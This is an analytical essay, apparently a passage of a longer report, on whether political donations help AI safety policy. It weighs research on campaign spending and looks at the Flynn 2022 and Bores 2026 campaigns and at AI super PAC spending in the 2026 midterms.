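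Campaign money may still be useful despite these results. The experiments provide little evidence about television, and they measured persuasion, whereas campaigns also pay to get existing supporters to vote. In North Carolina, canvassers from the group that worked with Kalla and Broockman raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points among the people they reached. How well a campaign spends its money may also matter as much as the amount it has. The same group ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. Targeting those voters in one state produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman.

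### Why primaries and lesser-known offices respond more

A leaflet or an advertisement can influence voters more in a primary, where every candidate has the same party label, than in a general election, where most voters need only the label to decide.

The experimental evidence that contacting voters sways primaries is weaker than donors often assume. In Kalla and Broockman's analysis, contact in primaries had an average effect of 4.5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to 10.4, so the data do not rule out zero. The estimate for ballot measures, which also lack party labels, is more precise, averaging 3.2 points with a range of 1.4 to 5.0. In the most striking result, from the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassing raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. All these figures apply to voters whom a campaign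 reached, so the effect on the overall vote would be smaller.

Voters also know less about candidates for lesser offices. In the surveys that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw used, nearly half of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. An ad about a House candidate therefore gives many viewers new information, which one about a president rarely does. The effect of 100 airings was largest in races for state treasurer, at about 0.35 points. A Newsday article about this research advised donors that their money would go further in such races than in presidential ones.

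Primaries are harder to forecast, which offsets part of their advantage. Suppose $1 million moves a two-candidate primary by 3 points, six times as much as in the worked example, but the forecast has a standard deviation of 15 points. The chance of winning then rises by about 8 percentage points, at a cost of $13 million per expected seat, which is three times as cost-effective as the worked example.

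For a donor who cares only about AI, the greater attraction of primaries is the long-term value of the seat. In a safe district, the winner of the primary will almost certainly go to Congress and may stay for a decade or more. The rivals also belong to the same party, so if they disagree about AI, the donor can change how the district is represented on AI without changing how it is represented on everything else. Other donors have noticed these advantages too. Cox finds that super PACs already account for most outside spending in House primaries.

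### Hard money and super PAC money

A dollar usually does more when a candidate spends it than when an outside group does, partly because candidates can buy advertising at lower prices. Federal law requires television and radio stations to offer candidates their lowest rate for a given slot in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs pay market rates, which by some accounts can be up to six times as much.

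Candidates can also coordinate their message, whereas a super PAC may run a clumsy advertisement on a subject the campaign would rather avoid, and the candidate cannot ask it to stop. Early contributions also help because journalists, endorsers and other donors treat them as a sign that a candidate is serious, which they do not do with money that a super PAC plans to spend later.

Some donors in this field claim that hard money is more than five times as effective as an outside group's spending on the same candidate. Stein-Perlman's estimate instead compares political gifts with gifts to the best advocacy groups.

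Advertising prices alone rarely produce such a large gap. If a super PAC spends 80 per cent of its budget on television at three times the candidate's rate and pays normal prices for everything else, each dollar buys what the candidate could get for 47 cents. Hard money is then about twice as effective. At six times the candidate's rate, it is three times as effective. It would be five times as effective only if the super PAC paid the sixfold rate and spent 96 per cent of its budget on television. Candidates have no legal right to a discount on online advertising, so the gap shrinks as campaigns move their budgets there.

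*Outside Spending in Senate Races* (Chaturvedi, 2018) provides the most direct support for the claim. It describes a study of elections from 2010 to 2014, which found that campaigns' own spending had five times the effect of independent expenditures. This ratio may not hold per dollar. If it compares equal percentage increases in spending, for example, and campaigns spend twice as much as outside groups, a dollar spent by a campaign has only two and a half times the effect of a dollar spent by an outside group. Outside groups also spend heavily in the hardest races, which can make their advertising look less effective than it is.

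Cox reaches a very different conclusion, that the independence of super PACs is "not a hindrance to their effectiveness". Cox estimates a model of House elections that covers every stage from the decision to run to the final vote, then simulates elections without super PACs. Results change little when both parties lose them, because the two sides' spending largely cancels out. When only one party loses them, the effects are lopsided, so small overall effects do not show that one side could safely stop spending. Cox argues in part that candidates who know what a super PAC's donors want can adjust their positions without any coordination, a form of influence that a study of votes would miss.

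Hard money is probably two or three times as effective as outside money in a typical House race. A fivefold advantage is possible where television is expensive, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule. If hard money is two and a half times as effective, a donor who gives one candidate the legal maximum of $7,000 in the tied race above has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of deciding who wins.

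Legal caps prevent large donors from putting most of their money into the more effective kind of campaign gift. For the money above the caps, the useful comparison is between giving to a super PAC and giving to a policy organisation.

### What one legislator can do

The House has 435 members and the Senate has 100, and few votes in either are close enough for one member to decide. Such close party-line votes will be especially rare in the new House, after an election in which Democrats gained more than 40 seats.

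Members have more influence before the vote. They can introduce a bill that nobody else would write, though Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills introduced. A seat on the right committee lets them question company executives, change a bill's wording and attach an amendment to a larger bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. They can also persuade colleagues who have no strong view. Most members know little about AI and will ask someone they trust, and a well-informed colleague may be more persuasive than a think tank.

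Nunn and Lugar's nuclear programme shows how much individual legislators can achieve, but Nunn chaired the Armed Services Committee and both men had been in the Senate for more than a decade. A first-term House member in the minority party has almost none of that power. A donor who expects advanced AI within a few years cannot wait for a newcomer to become a committee chair.

State legislators can achieve more in less time than members of Congress, as Scott Wiener did with SB 53. State races also cost less, and voters are less familiar with the candidates. The main risk is that Congress could preempt a state law that took years to pass.

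To complete the worked example, suppose, as a guess, that a new House member has a 5 per cent chance of making the difference between an AI law passing and failing. The $1 million raises the law's chance of passing by 2.5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.125 percentage points. A think tank would match this if it raised the law's chance by the same amount with $1 million. Because the think tank gift is tax-deductible, it would need to raise the law's chance by only about 0.08 points per $1 million to match the political gift at the same personal cost to the donor.

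Side effects could change this comparison. If the spending annoyed enough members of the other party to lower the law's chance of passing by 0.05 points, the backlash would cancel 40 per cent of the benefit.

The estimate is also very uncertain. With Levitt's figure for spending and a 1 per cent chance that the member makes the difference, the gift raises the law's chance of passing by about 0.015 percentage points. With Gerber's figure and a 20 per cent chance, it raises it by 2.2 points, nearly 150 times as much. Such estimates, including those that donors published for Alex Bores's 2026 campaign, are more useful for comparing candidates than for proving that political giving beats other uses of the money. Many of the same uncertainties apply to every candidate, so they matter less when comparing them.

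### Access to legislators

A contribution that does not affect who wins can still be useful if it gets the donor a hearing. This access is hard to study because legislators tend to meet people who agree with them, and those people also tend to donate. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), a summary from the American Journal of Political Science, reports growing agreement among researchers that most evidence on what contributions achieve is inadequate.

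*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports the first randomised field experiment on whether contributions help donors get access to officials. The activist group CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told randomly selected offices that the visitors were donors and told the others only that they were constituents.

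According to a report on Election Law Blog, 2.4 per cent of congressional offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when they thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, and 12.5 per cent did when they knew the visitors were donors. Random assignment makes the result credible, though with 191 offices these percentages represent a small number of meetings. The visitors were not famous or especially rich, and Kalla and Broockman suggest that big donors would get access even more easily.

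The experiment does not show why donors did better. Officials may have wanted contributions, or they may have expected donors to be better informed and more likely to vote, as the researchers acknowledged in comments that ThinkProgress quoted. The experiment also did not test whether the meetings changed any legislator's mind.

Donors may not have this advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. That result is less relevant to Congress, because a city clerk who handles records requests does not have to raise money for reelection.

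Access matters mainly because it can lead to influence over how a bill is drafted and how a committee amends it. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* argues that legislators ration their time and favour people who bring either electoral support or useful information. Think tanks can provide the information, so a donor who already funds good policy experts may gain little extra access by contributing to campaigns, while a donor with no such connections may gain more. Offering a contribution in exchange for an official act is a crime.

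### The case for small, targeted gifts

In 2022 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who had long been sceptical of political giving argued that small donors' money was unusually valuable to campaigns. Wealthy donors could already fund every promising organisation that worked on long-term risks, so a small donor's gift to one of them added little. But wealthy donors could not fully fund campaigns in the same way, because the law then limited each person's gifts to a candidate to $2,900 per election.

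The contributor also thought that the first few champions in Congress would matter most, because no member yet treated catastrophic risks from AI or engineered viruses as a priority. Even one champion could introduce bills on them. The contributor gave the example of a ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but conceded that good AI laws were much harder to identify. Ideally, each party would have a champion in each chamber.

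One reader objected that, according to political scientists, extra donations in congressional races have roughly no effect. That goes too far, given Gerber's results and the research on television, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a good candidate with more money will win. Another reader pointed out that rich donors can get around the caps by funding super PACs. This weakens the argument, but if hard money is two or three times as effective as super PAC money, a small donor still has a limited advantage.

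The claim about first champions has become less persuasive since 2022. Several legislators now have a record on AI safety, and the tenth will probably add less than the first did. Candidates have also learned that some donors fund people interested in AI, which gives them a reason to develop an interest. A donor should look for actions that took effort or lost the candidate support, such as backing a bill that the industry fought, and give less weight to questionnaire answers.

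The argument from scarcity has held up better. Much of the new AI wealth is going into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors a tax deduction as soon as they contribute. That money can go to a think tank but never to a candidate. Donors who have not yet contributed to such an account can still fund either, and they should decide before they take the deduction.

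## Two test cases: Carrick Flynn in 2022 and Alex Bores in 2026

Donors who worry about catastrophic risks have twice put large sums behind a single candidate in a Democratic primary for the House. Carrick Flynn, who had never held office, ran in Oregon in 2022. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had passed an AI safety law, ran in Manhattan in 2026. Flynn got half as many votes as the winner, and Bores lost by about four percentage points.

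### Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Flynn grew up in Oregon, worked in several African and Asian countries, and helped found the research centre GovAI. He moved back to Oregon in 2020 and ran for Congress two years later in the 6th District, which the state gained after the census. His main issue was preventing pandemics, and AI hardly came up. In *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*, the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantmaking, writing in a personal capacity, called the campaign a rare chance for small donors to have a large impact, because the law capped each person's gifts at $5,800. The grantmaker also disclosed that Flynn was a close friend. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* estimated that individual effective altruists gave about $900,000.

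Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put $10.5 million behind Flynn. That made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle up to then, according to *Politics and philosophy*, a May 2022 magazine article. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, ran most of the advertising, and the House Democrats' main super PAC also backed Flynn. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* counts $12.3 million in outside spending for Flynn and $1.7 million for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator and Flynn's main rival.

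Salinas won the nine-candidate race with about 38 per cent of the vote to Flynn's 19 per cent. Outside groups had spent about $1,200 for each of Flynn's roughly 10,400 votes and about $80 for each of hers. These averages do not show what one more dollar would have done, but the result shows that a sevenfold advantage in outside money was not enough for a weak candidate to win. A statistical model based on candidates' shares of fundraising would have given Flynn about an 85 per cent chance of winning. Such models work partly because donors prefer likely winners, but Bankman-Fried seems to have picked Flynn for his views.

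Carol Greenough, a Democratic organiser in the district, said that voters sometimes saw three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television and still did not know who he was. His website said he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked her what he had actually done. She found fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. Donors anywhere in the country could have looked up those figures before giving.

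Near the end, Protect Our Future attacked Salinas over matters as small as a $250 contribution from a drug company. Greenough thought the attacks weakened her for the general election. Salinas won the seat anyway, so Flynn's backers had spent money attacking someone who would soon have a vote on pandemic policy.

### What Flynn's supporters learned

*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, written by a supporter who had given the legal maximum, attributes the defeat mostly to avoidable weaknesses. Flynn had few local allies, had only recently returned to the state and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections, though he had lived abroad for much of that time. Rivals and a local news outlet portrayed him as a tool of the crypto industry. The same attack mostly failed against five candidates with more political experience whom Bankman-Fried had also supported, one with about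 $2 million and the others with about $1 million each. Several of them won or looked likely to.

That comparison suggests voters will tolerate a rich outside backer if they already know the candidate. The evidence is weak, since Bankman-Fried spent much less on the other races. The supporter also concludes that over 30 per cent of American effective altruists could have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they prepared properly, but a 19-point defeat is far too little evidence for such a broad claim.

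Supporters also misread a betting market during the campaign. It gave Flynn and Salinas about 50 per cent each, and they concluded that the race would be close, so a few extra votes might decide it. But even odds can also mean that nobody knows who is ahead. If a coin toss decides which of two candidates wins by 20 points, each has a 50 per cent chance, but a few extra votes would not change the result.

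*Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* criticises community leaders for recommending the maximum donation without even a rough estimate of how much it would help. One of the donors it quotes replied that he had talked to two campaign staff and read about the district before giving, but had no figure for how much each dollar would improve Flynn's chances.

### The argument against seeking office

In July 2022 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement should stop trying to win seats and concentrate on influencing people who already held them.

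Part of the argument was that a newcomer to Congress can do very little. Of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Flynn's supporters hoped he would push President Biden's $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress, but the plan had stalled even though Democrats already held the House. The contributor thought the main obstacle was the Senate, where a minority can block most bills and where Flynn would have had no vote. Forecasters also expected Republicans to take the House that November, and they did.

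The contributor also feared that running many candidates would turn effective altruism into a faction of the Democratic Party. Only about 3 per cent of effective altruists identified with the right, and almost all lived in districts where only a Democrat could win. Republicans would become harder to work with, and every opponent in every race would have a reason to attack effective altruism itself. The movement's great advantage was that nobody had organised against it, so it could push for changes on questions the two parties were not already fighting over.

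Flynn's supporter had drawn a more hopeful lesson from the same race, because opponents attacked Flynn's crypto money and inexperience but not effective altruism, even though Flynn was openly part of it. The contributor answered that crypto had been the easier target. A reader added that the case for running candidates might be much stronger in other countries.

The figure of 14 in 101 is less damning than it sounds, because one in seven is a fair success rate for new members and the count leaves out amendments to other members' bills. The worry about becoming a Democratic faction is harder to answer. The movement did come to face organised opposition, but candidates were not the main reason. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future formed in response to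 Anthropic's support for AI legislation. If he is right, working through existing legislators also provoked the industry.

Greenough agreed with the contributor's alternative. She thought spending time with committee chairs was quite effective, especially for people who became a source of reliable information. The contributor did not oppose all campaign gifts, and supporting Bores, who already held office and had taken up the issue, came fairly close to the approach the post recommended.

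### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked as an engineer at Palantir, a data company. He says he left over its work for the US immigration enforcement agency. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he took up AI safety after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and he sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly.

The version that the legislature passed covered developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, summarises its main requirements:

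- The developer must write a safety plan for preventing severe harm, and follow it.
- It must report safety incidents to the state, much as companies report breaches of computer security.
- It must not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The final law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

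The unusual effort Bores made to pass the bill is a much better reason to trust him on AI than a campaign promise would be. Leaders of the New York legislature decide which bills reach a vote, and technology lobbyists were pressing them to drop this one. Bores used up a good deal of goodwill to get it through, according to Neyman, who advises donors on political giving. Bores told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that a coalition of 55 organisations supported the bill.

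In October 2025 Bores entered the race to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th District. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June primary would decide it. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, was the favourite. He had worked for Nadler and Hochul, and Nadler later endorsed him.

### What donors expected their money to do

Neyman published his estimate on the day Bores announced, and unlike the appeals for Flynn it showed every step.

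He began by asking how likely Bores was to lose narrowly. Suppose the winning margin could fall anywhere between 0 and 30 points with equal probability. Then there is a 1 in 30 chance that it is under one point, a 2 in 3 chance that Bores is one of the top two, and a 1 in 2 chance that he is the one who falls short. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or about 1.1 per cent. A more detailed model raised this to 1.45 per cent. With an expected turnout of 90,000, Neyman put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 per cent. The rest is arithmetic:

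| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 extra votes at $300 each | $300,000 |
| Cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point ($300,000 ÷ 1.6) | about $190,000 |
| The same for launch-day gifts, which are worth 2.5 times as much because they attract endorsements | $75,000 |
| The same after allowing for a hostile super PAC's response | $85,000 |

At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, an expected seat cost $8.5 million, which is cheap for a congressional race. However, the estimate of $300 a vote was little more than an informed guess. Neyman started with about $100 a vote, based on experts' casual remarks and his own intuition, then tripled it because New York is expensive and the district is rich.

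He also estimated what a win would be worth. He thought that wise government decisions could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 5 percentage points compared with unwise ones, that Congress accounted for a tenth of this, and that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. He then doubled the result because Bores might go on to a more powerful job, and he put the chance of a cabinet post, for example, at 4 per cent. This gives a reduction in risk of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 2, or 1 in 5,000. None of these four numbers comes from data, and halving each of them would cut the estimate to a sixteenth.

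Neyman believed that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants who had given to Democrats. He advised technical researchers to multiply their chance of seeking a federal job by the good they would do in it, as a share of the good Bores would do in Congress, and not to donate if the result was more than 2 per cent. A researcher with a 10 per cent chance of applying, who would do 3 per cent as much good as Bores, scores 0.3 per cent and so should give under this rule. For people in AI policy the limit was 1 per cent, and many of them would be close to it.

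Other donors checked the work. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the model and replaced its single figures with ranges. Neyman's middle range for the cost of a one-point gain had been $40,000 to $170,000 on launch day. For gifts made later that year, Dickens found a range of $36,000 to $380,000. Uncertainty about the cost of a vote mattered most. Dickens also suspected that a 10 per cent allowance for the super PAC's response was too low.

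In December 2025 Neyman rated gifts to Bores at about 25 times the value of gifts to standard AI safety charities, including a fund that makes small grants. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, from April 2026, Neyman raised the estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent but estimated that a $3,500 gift would add only about five votes and increase that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points. An expected seat now cost nearly $35 million, about four times as much as on launch day. Gifts no longer helped attract endorsements as early ones had, and so much outside money had arrived that each extra dollar had less effect.

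### Leading the Future makes an example of Bores

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025. He was then well behind the leading candidates, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought he was a poor choice. Neyman, by contrast, saw a reason to target an underdog. If he loses, his attackers can claim credit whether or not they made a difference, and other politicians may then avoid the issue. A crypto industry super PAC had done something similar in 2024, when it spent heavily against Katie Porter in California's Senate race.

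According to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to write the rules. It said little about that in its advertisements and instead used them to attack Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors.

Public First's network started later and ended up spending almost twice as much:

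| By | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First network, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| March 2026 | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| End of the race | over $8.1 million | about $15 million |

The February figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), the March figures from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and the last row from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). With other groups included, supporters of AI safeguards spent about $19 million on Bores. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher. Outside spending totaled more than $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

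Anthropic's gifts were not for use in elections, and OpenAI's president gave as an individual, so this was only loosely the fight between Anthropic and OpenAI that headlines often described.

Bores had not been expected to talk much about AI, since few voters ranked it highly, but the attacks gave him a national audience and an opponent to campaign against. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), he called the spending a credential. Several observers, including Piper (2026) in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, concluded that it had helped him. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved.

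Calvin is hardly neutral, since Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, but the timing gives his claim some support. By March, opponents had spent nearly $2 million attacking Bores, and Public First had spent only $602,000 helping him. Public First's own poll that month put him at 20 per cent, one point ahead of Lasher. However, a candidate polling in single digits eight months before a primary is often just unknown, and Bores's ordinary campaigning would have raised his numbers too. The evidence shows at most that early attack advertisements did not stop him from rising.

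### Why Bores lost

Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1 per cent to Bores's 35.0 per cent, according to the Associated Press count cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

The simplest explanation is that the favourite won. Lasher had the retiring congressman's endorsement, the support of much of the party establishment, and millions of dollars from Bloomberg. Bores also had some prominent supporters, including Carolyn Maloney, who had represented part of the district in Congress. In October Neyman had guessed that Lasher would get 35 per cent and Bores 25 per cent, though the field was somewhat different then. Lasher finished 4 points above that guess and Bores 10 points above it.

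AI also did little to distinguish the two men. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters who wanted AI rules could support either. Most voters had other priorities. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, even after rising more than any other.

Bores lost by four points, a small enough gap that Leading the Future's $8.1 million in advertising could have decided the primary. But his supporters spent more than twice as much, and one result isn't enough to separate the effects of the two sides' spending.

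If turnout was near the 90,000 that Neyman expected, Bores lost by about 3,700 votes. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, closing the gap would have taken about $2.6 million in direct contributions, or roughly 740 more donors giving the $3,500 limit for the primary. These totals are probably too low because of diminishing returns, but they give some idea of what a larger group of small donors might achieve where super PAC money had failed.

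### How much was at stake

After winning, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and, unlike Bores, favours a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores (Politico, *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*).

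Lasher's position greatly reduces what Bores's supporters could have gained, because the two would probably vote the same way on an AI safety bill. Bores's advantage was that he understood the technology, had made AI his first priority and could have written bills and advised colleagues. Neyman's estimate relied on those qualities but did not subtract the good that Lasher might do.

If Lasher does, at a guess, 60 per cent as much for AI safety as Bores would have, electing Bores instead of him would have been worth only 40 per cent as much as replacing someone who does nothing on the issue. At April's price of $35 million per expected seat, that is like paying about $88 million to replace such a member.

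Public First's $15 million could instead have funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for about two and a half years at its 2025 grant rate. If donors had first considered how much the leading candidates differed, they might have chosen another race. They might also have noticed that ordinary legislative work had already won over both men.

### Whether the fight moved other politicians

Supporters also wanted to show politicians that a candidate could take on the industry and still win, and Lasher's views did not weaken that reason to spend. In April, Neyman reported hearing from contacts in Washington that members of Congress were being told to avoid AI safety positions for fear of Leading the Future. If a Bores win had removed that fear, the effect on other politicians could have mattered more than having him in Congress.

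Bores lost, but the fear seems to have faded somewhat. Leading the Future did not celebrate, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Kovacevich replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed. Both men have an interest in how others see the race, so politicians' behaviour is better evidence.

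One such politician, the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, soon proposed public ownership of AI companies, which goes much further than anything in the RAISE Act. He told The New Republic that he was not afraid of the industry's super PACs. In September Bores started Who Decides, a non-profit to help Democratic-leaning groups agree on AI policy. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Gioino that seven likely presidential contenders had contacted him since the primary, along with 16 members of Congress in a single week.

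Those 16 approached Bores just after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a burst of interest in AI safety in Washington, so the primary was only part of the reason. The White House had also become more interested in regulating advanced models, for its own reasons. Everyone who had contacted him was a Democrat, which will concern donors who want support from both parties.

### Comparing the campaigns

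| | Flynn, 2022 | Bores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in elected office | None | State legislator |
| Main message | Preventing pandemics | AI safeguards and resistance to the industry's money |
| Outside support | $12.3 million, mostly from one donor | About $19 million from several groups |
| Outside opposition | $1.7 million for Salinas | $8.1 million against Bores and $10 million for Lasher |
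| Estimate of what a gift would achieve | None that donors widely used | Published, with its inputs, and checked by others |
| Vote share | 19%, to the winner's 38% | 35%, to the winner's 39% |

Both men relied heavily on money from outside their districts, and many of Bores's donors worked in the AI industry. Voters reacted differently partly because they heard about different billionaires. In Oregon, a crypto billionaire paid for Flynn's advertisements, and voters reasonably wondered what he wanted. In Manhattan, the best-known billionaires were attacking Bores, so he could easily run as their victim even though his side had more outside money.

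Donors had learned from 2022. One who gave to both candidates wrote that the main lesson of Flynn's defeat was to check early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and that having won a local election is a very good sign. Neyman told readers that Bores would probably lose and warned them about the risks to their careers. Some of the enthusiasm of 2022 remained. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal from June 2026, called him "the best politician in a generation", and the first commenter pointed out that this was an extraordinary claim without comparable evidence.

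Two defeats are weak evidence about whether the odds were right. An optimist who thinks such candidates win 30 per cent of the time would put the chance of both losing at 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. A sceptic who thinks they win 10 per cent of the time would put it at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now raise the probability of the sceptic's view from 50 to about 62 per cent.

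Flynn's 19-point defeat is good evidence against running unknown candidates on one donor's money. Bores's result shows that a candidate can make AI safety a central issue, draw millions of dollars in attacks and still nearly win, at least among Manhattan Democrats. Neither race tested whether voters would punish a politician for opposing AI rules, because neither Salinas nor Lasher campaigned against such rules.

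## Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

The midterms are a broader test than the Manhattan primary, which was a single contest between two men who agreed about most AI rules. AI super PACs spent money on 68 House and Senate seats, and as part of their strategy, much of it went to candidates who were going to win anyway.

### Threat and reward

The AI groups borrowed their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the network builds a huge fund, attacks candidates who oppose the rules it wants, and gives money to allies or possible allies in both parties.

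Fairshake's most prominent target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When Brown lost, the network announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The attack on Brown was a warning to other legislators. Fairshake also helped elect more than 50 candidates that year, according to GZERO Media. Its support for candidates earned goodwill and, because most of it went to likely winners, gave Fairshake a high win rate to advertise.

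A super PAC network can make a threat cheaply, because it only has to carry it out once or twice. Suppose a House member thinks that sponsoring an AI bill brings a 5 per cent chance of becoming the next target, and that an attack would cut the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the member's chance of re-election by 0.05 × 10, or half a percentage point. A member who cares about AI will accept that, but one with no strong view and a dozen other bills to choose from may well pick another subject.

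The useful evidence of whether the threat works is how other legislators respond to an attack. If it works, those facing re-election should soon drop bills or soften their positions, and those retiring should change less. A high win rate is not evidence that the threat works, because a network can get one by backing candidates who were already likely to win. A target's defeat is not much better evidence, because the target may have lost for other reasons.

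Crypto's success after 2024 fits this theory but doesn't prove it. In her 2026 post *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, the writer Molly White argues that the industry's $130 million "worked", because politicians then proposed or passed bills that the industry had drafted. But Donald Trump, who already supported the industry, won the presidency in the same election, so Congress might have passed some of those bills without Fairshake.

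Other industries have adopted the approach. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that corporations had already spent $517 million on the midterms months before election day, 12 per cent more than in the entire 2024 cycle.

### The AI groups

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave it $75 million to promote light regulation and a single set of national rules. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. Gage also includes Building the Future, which campaigns for data centres, in this network. Alliance for a Better Future, an allied conservative group, backs Republicans.

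Public First started a few months later. It wants binding rules for the leading AI developers and hopes both parties will support them, so it too has an arm for each: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic's $40 million is not for elections, so other donors, including the company's chief executive and some of its researchers, pay for the campaigning. Allied groups have their own donors. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds You Can Push Back, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund Dream NYC.

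Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together started later and mainly attack their opponents. Guardrails Alliance raises money from AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy run Tomorrow Together. According to Gage, both groups want to make the industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to it.

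That aim is in tension with Public First's. If voters learn to distrust any candidate backed by AI money, they may also distrust the candidates Public First supports, since its best-known backer is an AI company.

Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". A victory for either man would therefore be poor evidence of what voters think about AI rules.

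### How much they spent

White's tracking website, Tech Influence Watch, puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million, while Transformer's tracker puts it at $72.3 million. The smaller figure is two days newer, so timing does not explain the difference.

Both trackers use federal filings, so they must differ over which groups or payments to include. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a hand-picked set of committees with known ties to the AI industry. White's Tech Influence Watch also covers crypto, and some groups are hard to classify. For example, a crypto billionaire funds You Can Push Back, but the group campaigns mostly on AI. About a quarter of the gap comes from the Senate race in South Carolina, where Tech Influence Watch lists $4.8 million of AI money behind the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, and Transformer lists $3.2 million.

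Another count, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), found only $21 million from groups sceptical of AI, less than half of Transformer's $44.4 million for the side that wants safeguards. The lower figure evidently leaves out Alex Bores, who had about $19 million in support. Rouhandeh names only two candidates who had more than $1 million in support from these groups, and Bores is not one of them.

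Both main totals date from the first week of November. Committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December, but they should change the totals only slightly, because super PACs had to report late advertising within 24 hours. The reports are more useful for identifying late donors and showing how much cash each group has left. The November figures are the best available until someone has analysed the AI groups' reports.

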